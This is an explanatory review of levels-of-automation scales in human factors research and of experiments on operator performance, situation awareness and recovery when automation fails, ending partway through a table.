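Each stage can have any level from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has a profile of four levels instead of one number. Parasuraman and colleagues intended their model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. A designer would propose a profile and judge it first by its likely effects on the operator's performance, then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

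### The same medical aid on three scales

Suppose an intensive care unit uses an aid to control a patient's blood sugar. A sensor measures the sugar level, and the aid predicts how it will change and recommends a single insulin rate. If the nurse approves, the aid sets the pump to that rate. She also watches the patient herself and can enter a different rate.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the aid is at level 5 because it carries out its recommendation only with approval. On Endsley and Kaber's scale, it is at level 6, blended decision making, because the nurse and computer both monitor, generate options and select one, and the computer then implements it. In the four-stage model, the aid is highly automated for acquisition, analysis and implementation, and moderately automated for decision selection.

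The same change can count as less automation on one scale and more on another. Suppose the designers change the aid so that it lists three suitable rates without recommending one, and the nurse has to pick from the list. The aid drops from level 5 to level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because it now only narrows the options. It rises from level 6 to level 7 on Endsley and Kaber's scale because the computer alone now generates the options, even though the nurse alone selects one.

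A level number therefore means little unless the writer names the scale. Even then, it can leave out important information, such as whether the person or the computer carries out the action. At Sheridan and Verplank's level 3, the computer normally leaves the action to the person, but this aid still sets the pump.

### Degree of automation

To compare systems that differ in both stage and level, researchers use the degree of automation. Provided that everything else about two systems is equal, they rank them by three rules:

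- At the same stage, a higher level counts as more automation. An aid that gives a single diagnosis ranks above one that lists several possible diagnoses.
- At the same level, a later stage counts as more. An aid that recommends one treatment ranks above one that gives one diagnosis.
- A higher level at a later stage also counts as more. An aid that starts a treatment unless the doctor objects ranks above one that lists possible diagnoses.

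The second rule is easier to accept because a system that automates a late stage usually automates the earlier ones too. An aid that recommends a treatment has normally gathered and analysed the patient's data first, so it leaves the doctor less to do.

In the simplest case, where each system automates one stage, the rules amount to what mathematicians call dominance. If system A automates stage *s*(A) at level *l*(A), and system B automates stage *s*(B) at level *l*(B), then B has the higher degree of automation when

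*s*(B) ≥ *s*(A) and *l*(B) ≥ *l*(A),

and at least one of the two is strictly greater.

These rules can't rank some pairs of automated systems. Suppose one hospital has an aid that diagnoses patients by itself and leaves the treatment to the doctor. Another hospital has an aid that leaves the diagnosis to the doctor and then lists possible treatments for her to choose from. The first aid has a high level of automation at an early stage, and the second has a low level at a later stage. The first is more automated only if level matters more than stage.

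It might seem that a formula could settle this. Let the levels run from 1 (low) to 3 (high), so that the diagnosis aid is at stage 2 and level 3 and the treatment aid is at stage 3 and level 1. The result depends on how much weight the formula gives to the stage:

| Formula | Diagnosis aid | Treatment aid |
|---|---|---|
| Stage + level | 5 | 4 |
| 2 × stage + level | 7 | 7 |
| 3 × stage + level | 9 | 10 |

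Nobody has measured how many levels one stage is equivalent to, so there is no reason to prefer any of these formulas over the others. All three rank two systems the same way when one dominates the other, so researchers can rank such pairs without choosing a formula.

The ranks also don't show how far apart two systems are. Level 6 is not twice as much automation as level 3. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the step from needing the operator's approval to acting unless the operator objects changes what happens when nobody responds, while the step from level 8 to level 9 might make no difference to an operator who never asks for a report.

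This limits what a researcher can conclude from a graph. The invented air traffic control scores, for example, fell in a straight line only because the versions were treated as equally far apart. If the step from recommending a solution to acting unless the controller objects is three times as large as the others, the same scores form a curve. Changing the spacing doesn't affect whether scores rise, fall or peak as the degree of automation increases, so researchers can test for those patterns, but they can't test whether performance changes at a steady rate.

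Rankings are also hard to compare between studies. A researcher who tests three systems might rank them 1, 2 and 3, from least to most automated, but the third may be less automated than the first system in another study.

### Six scenarios from a nuclear simulator

In a laboratory experiment, a researcher can build two versions of one aid that differ only in the stage or level of automation. Grading the automation in a working plant is much harder because hundreds of devices act at different times. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* describes Jamieson and Skraaning's attempt to do this with data from a 1998 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway.

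The original researchers believed that in real work the level of automation can't be separated from the task, and that an experiment which separated them would give artificial results. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer therefore developed six realistic scenarios that differed in both, and classified them by level of automation. However, the results were hard to interpret, because any difference in results between scenarios could be due to the automation or to the events.

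Jamieson and Skraaning hoped to make the results clearer by checking the experts' classification against technical data. They considered five types of automatic device: controllers; interlocks; limitations, which keep values within their operating range; protections, which keep values within safety limits; and programs, which switch groups of components on or off in a set order. For each scenario, they knew how many devices of each type were involved, how long the devices were active, and how much the crew did by hand in place of the automation.

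Several indexes combine these figures. One subtracts the number of manual replacements from the number of actions by controllers, protections and programs. Another does the same with durations. Others combine counts with durations, ignore the manual work, or treat each type of device separately.

Such indexes can rank the same scenarios differently. Suppose automatic devices act 12 times in scenario A and the crew replaces them by hand five times, while in scenario B the devices act nine times and the crew replaces them once. If the researcher subtracts the manual actions from the automatic ones, B has more automation, by eight to seven. If the researcher counts only the automatic actions, A has more, by 12 to nine. If the index measures duration instead, a single controller that runs for an hour can count for more than a program that switches 20 pumps in a minute.

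The real indexes gave widely different results, and the researchers couldn't match them to the experts' classification. They could justify almost any classification of a scenario by choosing a suitable index. One interpretation, which they called pessimistic, is that level of automation may be an abstraction with no basis in real work.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. Levels of automation describe authority, meaning who decides and who can object, whereas the indexes measured activity. A controller that holds a pressure steady for an hour has no more authority than one that does so for ten minutes. The six scenarios also involved different tasks, so they didn't meet the condition that everything else be equal. But the attempt shows that grading a whole plant's automation depends on somebody's judgement about what to count, which technical data can't easily confirm or correct.

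### Do the scales help designers?

According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank never meant their levels of automation as a guide to design, although critics have faulted the levels for not being one. Sheridan was surprised by how seriously people took them. In a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, researchers debated whether such scales can guide design. They also discussed whether research methods were falling behind the rapid development of automated vehicles, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

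Kaber, who had helped create one of the scales, opened the debate with a critical review. He acknowledged that experiments with levels of automation had produced inconsistent results, and that models of how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. He still wanted to keep the levels and make them more detailed. Kaber summarised his position in a later talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019). He said that researchers need to describe how people respond to each level, then use those descriptions to build more detailed frameworks for designers. His example was the scale for automated vehicles published by SAE International, an engineering standards body.

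Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, agreed with much of his criticism but doubted that more detail would help. To predict how operators will perform with a new design, a designer would need a lot of data on human performance under similar conditions. Researchers had recognised this need in 1951, but in 1985 a reviewer of methods for dividing work between people and machines wrote that the data did not exist and probably never would. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed, and after 65 years of imprecise predictions they suspected that the problem was the concept itself rather than a lack of data.

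They also objected to Kaber's argument that researchers should keep the levels until they have something better. They replied that designers of safety-critical systems shouldn't rely on a model that predicts poorly just because no replacement exists.

A 2013 report by a working group for the FAA described several airlines that had written policies arranging cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy of levels. After using these policies, some of the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots can switch the autopilot, autothrottle, flight director and flight management system on and off in different combinations. They changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

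The second example came from oil drilling. At a 2014 workshop, an engineer from the oil services company Schlumberger said that a technical group on drilling automation had discussed the scales of Sheridan and Verplank and of Endsley and Kaber over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson asked him to confirm this, he replied that the idea was an abstraction that did not suit the design of drilling automation.

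Kaber cited SAE's adoption of a scale as evidence that levels of automation are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that the 2016 version left out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in braking or steering. They took the omission as a sign that the scale was a negotiated simplification, and doubted how well it could support design or regulation.

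The airlines' experience is good evidence against using a single ladder for a whole cockpit, but weaker evidence against grading one function at a time, as the four-stage model allows. Jamieson and Skraaning warned that researchers who use a separate hierarchy for each stage or function, and let the levels change with the situation, may end up describing individual cases instead of making general predictions. The drilling example is weaker evidence than the airlines' experience, because it records the silence of an audience at one workshop.

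Others defended the scales more strongly. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argued that simplifying some parts of the degree-of-automation model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Endsley continued to treat the level as a central design decision. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she describes the level as how much to automate, a choice made alongside what to automate and when, and she allows the level for a task to change as needs change.

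These positions conflict less if we separate describing a system from predicting how people will perform with it. A hospital that buys the insulin aid can use Sheridan and Verplank's levels to specify that the pump must wait for the nurse's approval, and for that purpose the levels need only be clear. If the hospital also wants to know whether nurses will notice a faulty sensor sooner at level 4 than at level 6, it needs experimental results. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the scales might support such predictions for simple tasks. They objected to applying them to complex work, because most of the experiments had tested students on laboratory tasks.

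The scales also leave out some design questions. While planning highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that coordinates the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. Two control rooms could differ in these ways and still have the same level of automation at every stage.

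Designers have continued to adapt the scales. *Designing by Degree* starts from an eight-level scale developed at NASA and gives each level a descriptive name. It combines the levels with reusable patterns for dividing work between people and machines, so that engineers, commanders and policymakers can discuss a design in the same terms.

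## What did the first experiments with intermediate levels find?

Participants in Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment made navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. The researchers compared five ways of dividing the work:

| Version | Expert system | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Does nothing | Decides and acts |
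| Decision support | Makes suggestions | Decides and acts |
| Consensual | Decides, and acts if the person agrees | Agrees or refuses |
| Monitored | Decides, and acts unless the person objects | Can object |
| Full automation | Decides and acts | Watches |

The last four correspond roughly to levels 4, 5, 6 and 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Later the expert system failed, and participants had to decide without it.

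Participants who had worked with the automation took longer over these decisions, and slower decisions were associated with lower SA. The automation had reduced their comprehension but not their perception, so they could still report the facts in front of them but understood less well what those facts meant for the choice of route. They lost less SA with versions of the automation that left them more control.

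Nothing in these results favours the middle versions over manual control. They suggest that a designer who has to automate part of a decision can limit the harm by leaving the rest to the person.

### Was passive processing the cause?

Endsley and Kiris concluded that situation awareness most likely fell under automation because operators shifted from active to passive processing, following decisions instead of making them.

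The SA scores fit this explanation, since someone who had stopped watching should have missed basic facts too. Lost feedback is a less likely cause here than in flying, because choosing a route doesn't depend on the feel of a control column. Skill loss is probably not the cause either, because a short experiment gives a skill little time to fade.

But ruling out the alternatives this way is weaker evidence than testing the explanation directly. A person who is half as attentive may still notice a distance or a road number but have too little attention left to work out what it implies. A lapse of vigilance could therefore lower comprehension before it lowered perception.

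The decision times could also have other causes. Participants in the manual condition had been making unaided decisions all along, so nothing changed for them when the expert system failed. The others had to switch procedures and then do a job they had not been doing, which could slow them down even if their SA was good.

Researchers could help separate these causes by asking some participants to commit to a route of their own before seeing the expert system's choice. They would process the problem actively while the automation still made the decision. If they kept their comprehension and recovered faster than people who only watched, the case for passive processing as a cause would be much stronger.

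### Ten levels and a screen of moving boxes

Endsley and Kaber tested all ten levels of their scale in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. They had described the experiment two years earlier, in 1997. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. Participants were rewarded for eliminating a box before it reached the centre and penalised if it got there. They got no credit for eliminating part of a box. They needed a strategy because they could not eliminate every box and boxes could collide.

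Thirty university students did the task in four ten-minute trials. In two of the trials, the automation handed control at three random moments to the student, who then worked by hand for one minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked SAGAT questions.

Some of the ten levels differ only in who generates the options or who selects one, so comparing them shows the effect of automating that role:

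| Role that changes | Levels compared | Number of boxes dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| Generating options | 3 (person), 5 (both), 7 (computer) | Lower when both did it |
| Selecting, when both generate | 5 (person), 6 (both), 8 (computer) | No significant difference |
| Selecting, when the computer generates | 7 (person), 9 (computer) | No significant difference |

Help with implementing the strategy made the largest difference. At level 2 (action support) and level 3 (batch processing), students chose the strategy and the computer carried out some or all of it. Students dealt with considerably more boxes at these levels than with manual control, and more than at levels where the computer also helped with the strategy.

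The levels ranked differently when measured by the number of boxes that reached the centre. Students overlooked the most boxes when they worked by hand, and they overlooked fewer as automation increased. They overlooked the fewest at level 7, where the computer generates the options and the person selects one, and at level 8, where both generate options and the computer selects.

At level 8, students dealt with fewer boxes than at levels 2 and 3 but also let few of them expire. At the lower levels, they may have been choosing easy boxes while urgent ones expired, though the two counts alone can't confirm this. Which level is better depends on the job. In air traffic control, for example, overlooking one conflict is worse than handling fewer routine requests.

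### Why sharing the planning did worse

Students dealt with significantly fewer boxes when they and the computer both generated strategies than when either did so alone. Kaber and Endsley suggested that having to generate strategies may have overloaded the students. That can't be the whole explanation, because students who generated every strategy themselves, at levels 2 and 3, did better. The extra load must have come from combining their own strategies with the computer's.

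Suppose a student needs four seconds to work out which boxes to eliminate next. If the computer makes the plan and she can read it in two seconds, she saves two seconds. If she and the computer both make plans, she spends four seconds on her own, two reading the computer's and perhaps one more comparing them, for a total of seven. The boxes keep moving during that time, so either plan may be out of date by the time she has chosen.

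On this account, the disadvantage depends on time pressure. A doctor with a week to choose a treatment loses little by comparing her plan with a computer's, and may catch a mistake in one of them. In the box task, a student could lose a box by delaying a few seconds. The result is therefore a reason for caution about decision aids in fast work, where an operator may do better to plan alone or to choose from the computer's plans than to do both.

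### Recovery after the failures

When the automation stopped, students regained control sooner and dealt with more boxes by hand if they had been taking part in implementation, such as by choosing boxes one at a time. Of the automated levels on the scale, only action support (level 2) and shared control (level 4) involve the person in implementation. Students recovered worst from levels 3 and 8, where they lined up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to students thinking about future boxes and ignoring the present state of the system, including the failure.

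Similarly, a controller who gave her software a list of six instructions to send to aircraft might already be planning the seventh if the software stopped after the second.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* concludes more broadly that removing the operator from implementation harms recovery. The two explanations lead to different designs. If the problem is planning too far ahead, the computer can still carry out the actions, provided the operator approves each one when it falls due. If operators need to carry out some of the work themselves, this approval would not be enough.

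Batch processing was one of the best levels while the computer worked but one of the worst after it stopped. Action support, only one step above manual control, has the strongest overall case because students dealt with many boxes and still took part in implementation.

The failures were a mild test of recovery, because they came three times in ten minutes and gave students regular practice by hand.

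### Better comprehension with more automation

Of the three levels of SA, only comprehension differed significantly between the conditions. Students understood their tasks' priorities and their own progress better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10 than at the other levels, including manual control. At these four levels, the computer selects the strategy or shares in selecting it. Students also reported less workload when the computer selected the strategy, although performance improved only slightly. Kaber and Endsley thought that students who had to monitor, generate strategies and select one had too little time to take in the boxes.

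In the box task, even students under full automation, the most passive role on the scale, understood the situation better than those who worked by hand. Endsley and Kiris had found nearly the opposite: people who handed decisions to an expert system understood the situation less well.

The two results are compatible if automation removes a reason to think about the situation but also frees time to do so. Someone choosing a route may have enough time without help, so she gains little from the automation and thinks less. The extra time may matter more to someone facing a screen full of moving boxes. This explanation was proposed after the fact, but researchers could test it by slowing the boxes down to see whether the advantage of the higher levels disappears. Even if the explanation is wrong, the results show that passive processing does not always lower comprehension.

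Good comprehension also did not ensure good recovery. Level 8 was among the best for comprehension but among the worst for recovery. The researchers measured the two in separate trials, and a student could know which boxes mattered most without noticing that the computer had stopped processing them. To predict recovery, SA questions probably have to cover the state of the automation as well as the task.

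### A remote-controlled robot

*Design of automation for telerobots* (Kaber, Onal and Endsley, 2000) applied levels of automation to a simulated telerobot, a robot that a person controls from a distance. While the automation worked, performance improved and workload fell at the higher levels, where the computer did more of the processing. But at those levels, operators had lower SA for some parts of the task and coped less well when the automation failed.

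In the box task, students had dealt with more boxes at low levels of automation in normal running. The results may have differed because controlling a robot from a distance is slow and awkward, so a computer helps more by taking over more of the job. With the boxes, students gained most from help in carrying out their own plans, and further help with the planning caused delays. The best level in normal running seems to depend on which part of a task people find hard.

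### Switching the automation on and off

A designer can vary when automation is in use as well as how much it does. In adaptive automation, the system passes control of a task back and forth between the person and the computer. It may switch at fixed times, after certain events, or when a measure of the operator's workload or performance crosses a limit. If the operator decides when to switch, some researchers call the system adaptable rather than adaptive.

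Adaptive automation is usually meant to keep the operator's workload manageable and to stop her from falling out of the loop. Parasuraman and two colleagues used it in 1996, when they had the computer return control of the gauges to participants for ten minutes.

Other early experiments switched between manual and automatic control much faster. In *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, Scallen, Hancock and Duley had pilots carry out a tracking task that changed between the two at fixed intervals of up to 60 seconds. The pilots managed fuel and monitored the system by hand throughout. They spent five minutes in each of nine conditions, which combined three intervals with three levels of tracking difficulty. Both the interval and the difficulty significantly affected tracking.

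Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, combined adaptive automation with different levels of automation. Participants did a main control task and watched gauges as a secondary task. They used the automation for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time and did the main task by hand for the rest. The researchers compared these conditions with fully manual and fully automatic control. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a thesis that appears to describe the same experiment, lists thirty participants and five levels: batch processing, shared control, blended decision making, supervisory control and full automation.

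SA and performance in the control task depended mainly on the level of automation, while participants' perceived workload and how well they monitored the gauges depended mainly on the share of time under automation. When the computer ran the control task for longer, participants had more attention to spare and monitored the gauges better.

Designers should therefore look first at how long the automation runs if they want to free an operator for a second job, and at the level of automation if they want to improve the automated job.

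Participants performed best with batch processing. Intermediate levels gave them higher SA, but not better performance or less workload. In the box task, too, SA and performance were best at different levels.

The effect of the level of automation depended on its timing. Performance was best overall with batch processing, and best overall when the automation ran for the longest share of the time, but batch processing did not do best at that longest share. A designer therefore can't assume that the best level from one experiment and the best schedule from another will work best together, and has to test the combination.

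Participants in this experiment returned to manual control when the schedule required it, not because the automation had failed. The results are therefore much better evidence of how people perform when they regularly share a task with a computer than of how they cope when it stops without warning.

### Are the middle levels best?

The table shows which levels did best on the main outcomes of the four experiments. Numbers refer to Endsley and Kaber's scale.

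| Experiment | Outcome | Best levels |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 1995 | Comprehension | The least automated |
| | Decision time after the failure | The least automated |
| Moving boxes, 1999 | Boxes dealt with | 2 and 3 |
| | Fewest boxes overlooked | 7 and 8 |
| | Comprehension | 6, 8, 9 and 10 |
| | Recovery | Those in which the person helps to implement |
| Telerobot, 2000 | Performance in normal running | The higher levels |
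| | Recovery | The lower levels |
| Adaptive automation, 2004 | Performance in the control task | 3 |
| | SA | Intermediate |

Whether these results favour intermediate automation depends on which levels count as intermediate. In their 1997 article, Kaber and Endsley called levels 2 and 3 "low-intermediate" and concluded that intermediate levels improve performance, but in the 2004 paper, batch processing (level 3) counts as low-level automation.

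Eight of the ten levels lie between full manual control and full automation. If the best level were a matter of chance, an intermediate level would do best in four out of five experiments. The finding that some intermediate level did best is therefore not very informative.

The experiments support the claim that a partly automated task can go better than the same task done entirely by hand or entirely by computer. Endsley and Kaber's students dealt with more boxes at levels 2 and 3 than with manual control or at the higher levels. But a designer aiming for the centre of the scale might choose level 4, 5 or 6, where the person and the computer share the work of generating options, and sharing that work reduced performance.

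A designer might still choose a middle level as a compromise. In the telerobot study, performance was better at the higher levels during normal operation and at the lower levels after failures. A middle level might be acceptable in both conditions without being the best in either.

The experiments were also small. Thirty students completed four trials each, for a total of 120. Divided evenly among ten levels, that is 12 trials per level, six with failures and six with SA questions. Ten levels can be paired in 45 ways. If the levels made no difference and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons, about two of the 45 comparisons would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. With so few trials, the lack of a significant difference between human and computer selection is weak evidence that it doesn't matter who selects.

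Endsley worked on all four experiments, so an independent replication would add more than another study by the same group. Experienced operators might also respond differently from the students, who had no working routines to rely on.

*Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation* (Kaber, 2000) describes a more realistic test that Kaber had planned, using a simulator of the MD-11 airliner with five of the ten levels. Private pilots were to fly a version of the Cali approach, including the late change of runway, and reprogram the route under time pressure. Kaber would then test airline pilots on a different scenario, because they would probably know the Cali accident and its causes too well to be surprised. Such a test would show whether the levels matter to people who already know how to fly and must correct a wrong route instead of just continuing a task by hand.

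A later analysis pooled these studies with others, which helps make up for their small samples. But an average over many tasks can hide the most useful result of the box experiment, that the effect of automation depended on the role it took over. Help with carrying out actions improved performance in normal operation, while shared planning made it worse. A designer who knows only that a system is "moderately automated" can't tell which effect to expect.

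## Does more help in normal running mean worse recovery after a failure?

The first experiments with intermediate levels of automation were small and gave conflicting results about recovery after a failure. So in 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

They were testing what they called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall farther. In this trade-off, a higher degree of automation improves routine performance (how well the operator and automation do together while the automation works) but worsens performance when the automation fails. They also expected workload and situation awareness to fall as the degree of automation rose.

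### How the researchers pooled the experiments

A meta-analysis normally averages effect sizes, such as the difference between two conditions measured in standard deviations. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues used only the rank order of the conditions.

They ranked the versions in each study by degree of automation, using the dominance rules for stage and level. Manual control, if included, got rank 0. They then ranked the same versions by results, giving versions that did not differ significantly the same rank. To compare the two rankings, they calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order).

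Suppose a study compares three aids with degrees of automation 1, 2 and 3. After a breakdown, people who had used the least automated aid perform best, so it gets performance rank 3. The other two aids do not differ significantly, so they share ranks 1 and 2 and get 1.5 each. With ties only in the performance ranking, the formula is

τ = (C − D) / √(N × (N − T)),

where N is the number of pairs of aids, C is the number of pairs in which the more automated aid did better, D is the number in which it did worse, and T is the number tied on performance. Three aids make three pairs. The more automated aid did worse in two of them, and the third is a tie, so τ = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −0.82. Without the tie it would have been −1.

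Finally, the researchers averaged the taus for each outcome. Every study counted equally, whatever its size.

### Firm gains and less certain costs

| Outcome as automation increases | Studies | Average tau | Results of individual studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no effect, 1 worse |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 little or no effect, 1 better |
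| SA | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 4 no effect, 2 higher |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no effect, 2 higher |

The gain in routine performance is the best-supported result, since only one of 16 studies found the opposite. The evidence for the drawbacks is weaker. Onnasch and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. The averages for return-to-manual performance and situation awareness were significant on those tests, with p-values of 0.031 and 0.049. A two-tailed test would double both values, putting them above the usual threshold of 0.05. The average for workload was not significant even on the one-tailed test.

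A one-tailed test is defensible here because the researchers had predicted the direction. The comparison within studies also supports them. Tau was higher for routine performance than for recovery in every study that measured both, except one that found no effect on either.

The average for situation awareness (SA) is harder to interpret because it combines SAGAT scores, self-ratings and errors such as following wrong advice. Self-ratings are a poor guide to SA, and inferring a loss of SA from an error is circular.

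The nine recovery studies are also not fully independent, because Endsley, Parasuraman or Manzey wrote or co-wrote nearly all of them. They include three of the experiments with intermediate levels of automation, which are the route-planning experiment (−0.84), the telerobot (−0.41) and the box task (+0.03). Most of the 18 experiments used mainly students, and studies of licensed nuclear crews have since produced contrary evidence.

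### What a rank correlation hides

Kendall's tau shows the direction of a trend but not its size. A delay of two seconds counts the same as a delay of two minutes if both are statistically significant. A real but moderate difference in a small study counts as a tie, which pulls the average towards zero.

Tau also gives little information about the shape of a trend. The earlier example had three invented patterns of recovery across five versions of an air traffic control system. If every difference is significant, tau is −1 for the straight decline, −0.77 for the sudden drop, and −0.40 for the pattern in which a middle version does best. A negative average is therefore compatible with all three.

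Onnasch and colleagues nevertheless took the trade-off as evidence against advice that medium degrees of automation are best. They wrote that each increase seems to raise the risk of poor recovery, so no degree of automation is low enough to bring benefits without drawbacks. Their results do cast doubt on a general rule favouring medium automation, but an average tau of −0.34 can't show that every increase raises the risk.

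Including manual control as rank 0 creates another problem. Suppose people using three different aids are equally slow to recover, and all are slower than people who worked by hand throughout. Tau is then −0.71, even though the degree of automation made no difference among the aids. Some of the average effect may therefore reflect the already known difference between having some automation and having none.

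The method can also hide disagreements, because the researchers merged several measures of the same outcome into one ranking. They gave the box task a tau of +0.64 for routine performance, although the levels of automation at which students dealt with the most boxes were not those at which they overlooked the fewest. A designer who cares about only one of these results can't tell it from the combined figure.

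### The boundary between analysing and choosing

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. It did not visibly differ between students and experts, or with the number of tasks or the type of display, though there were too few studies to rule out such effects. It did seem to depend on the stage of automation.

They proposed a critical boundary between analysing information and choosing actions. Conflict-detection software that highlights two converging aircraft stays within analysis, while software that recommends a turn crosses the boundary. If the software only highlights the aircraft, the air traffic controller still has to decide what to do, so she has a reason to work out where both are going. The researchers suggested that making this decision keeps her better prepared to take over, much as people remember an answer better if they produced it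 themselves.

Six of the 18 studies compared aids on both sides of the boundary. For these six, the researchers reported an average tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance, both stronger than the averages for all the studies. They advised keeping operators at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery is a serious concern.

The figure of −0.90 is based on only two of the six studies, because the study-by-study results include no return-to-manual values for the other four. The values are −0.82 for an experiment published in 2012 and −1 for one published in 2011. Manzey, Onnasch and Juliane Reichenbach carried out both, so the evidence for a sharp drop in recovery at the boundary comes from one group of researchers, two of whom also worked on the meta-analysis. The average for the other seven recovery studies is only −0.17,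 which is not significantly different from zero on the same one-tailed test.

More studies of this kind might still not establish the boundary. An aid that highlights a problem can leave the operator much more work than one that solves it, so a large difference in recovery could be due to the size of the step between the two aids rather than its position. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare steps of equal size on either side of the boundary, but a ranking doesn't show which steps are equal.

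In *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, an experiment at Texas Tech University, the drop began with automated analysis, one stage before the proposed boundary. The 72 participants used a collision-detection system that automated one of the four stages. When the automation was unreliable, they took significantly longer to detect collisions with the later stages automated than with information acquisition automated.

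The researchers also tested situation awareness (SA) by checking how well participants had monitored details of the aircraft. Lower SA for altitude and destination statistically accounted for the slower detection. This fits the idea that people who are given a ready-made analysis stop gathering the facts behind it. But the study didn't vary SA independently of the automation, so a third factor, such as reduced effort, could have both lowered SA and slowed detection.

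### Wrong advice about ice

Pilots in an icing experiment used an aid that could give wrong advice while still running. Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can change how the aircraft handles. A stall that starts at the wing requires nearly the opposite actions from one that starts at the tail, so a wrong diagnosis can be worse than none.

Engineers were then developing a "smart icing system" to detect the danger. As Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) described it, the whole aircraft would act as an ice sensor. The system would detect ice and also measure how it was affecting performance and control during the flight.

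Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two ways of presenting such a system's output. A status display showed pilots the icing condition, and a command display showed them what to do. Of the 27 pilots, nine used the status display, nine used the command display, and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing encounters. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared, and whether the autopilot was in use.

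Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without an aid when the information was accurate, but worse when it was wrong. Wrong information was particularly harmful with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

A pilot with a status display still has to work out what action the reported condition calls for, which gives her a chance to notice that the report doesn't match the aircraft's behavior. A command leaves out that step, and in an unfamiliar condition she also knows less that would help her question it. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable.

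This is direct evidence that whether an aid assesses or advises matters to trained pilots, although nine pilots per group is a small sample. The aid kept running and the pilots had to decide whether to believe it, so the experiment isn't evidence about return to manual. Onnasch and colleagues included it among the six experiments that crossed the boundary, but their averages used only its results for routine performance. Handling wrong advice takes different skills from handling a shutdown, and a design that helps with one failure may not help with the other.

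### Taking over in simulated air traffic control

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since tested the lumberjack effect with much larger groups. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) assigned 102 students to each of two aids. The students practised the air traffic task by hand for half an hour, then worked with their aid for three half-hour periods.

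The lower-degree aid highlighted every pair of aircraft flying at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would come too close (a conflict) and others would narrowly miss, so the student had to judge each pair and intervene if necessary. The higher-degree aid resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Each student met 30 conflicts and 18 near misses. Both aids failed on the same six conflicts, which the lower-degree aid did not highlight and the higher-degree aid did not resolve.

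Students with the higher-degree aid took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts that the automation had missed, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. At 510 knots, a typical speed in the simulation, an aircraft covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, and the required separation was five nautical miles. The two groups did not differ reliably in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved.

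The group with the lower-degree aid also intervened more often in near misses that needed no action. They may have been readier to intervene in general, which would explain both their additional false alarms and their faster responses to real conflicts. Better knowledge of the traffic could also explain their speed, but Griffiths and colleagues did not measure SA, so they could not test this.

The experiment also did not measure how well the groups dealt with conflicts while the automation worked, so it did not test the gain in routine performance that the lumberjack effect predicts. It does support the effect's prediction about failures, at least for speed. Because one aid supported the early stages and the other carried out actions, the experiment also can't show at what point between them performance after a failure starts to worsen.

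The researchers paused the simulation every three minutes and asked students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement on ten-point scales. They wanted to know whether a system could predict a poor takeover and adapt in time. In an earlier experiment with the same higher-degree aid (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2022), people took over more slowly after their trust rose above their own average. Those who trusted the aid most to begin with slowed the most, by 9.8 seconds for each extra point of trust.

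The 2025 experiment did not reproduce that result, although it had as many students using the same aid. Trust did not predict takeover speed. Across both aids, a one-point rise in a student's trust was associated with 1.36 times the odds of resolving a conflict the automation had missed. These two experiments don't support using a rise in trust as a warning sign, although a link between trust and complacency is plausible.

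Workload was a better predictor in the later experiment. When a student reported workload one point above their own average, their odds of resolving a missed conflict were lower by a factor of 1.75. This complicates the trade-off, because automation might improve an overloaded operator's recovery by reducing her workload while harming it in another way. Students using the higher-degree aid reported slightly less workload, but the difference was not statistically significant.

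### When the simpler aid fails

Another experiment from the same university, also published in 2025, gave some participants both aids. The 192 participants worked in four groups, and the automation failed only once. The table compares how each group dealt with the failure.

| Aids available | Aid that failed | Result compared with the higher-degree aid alone |
|---|---|---|
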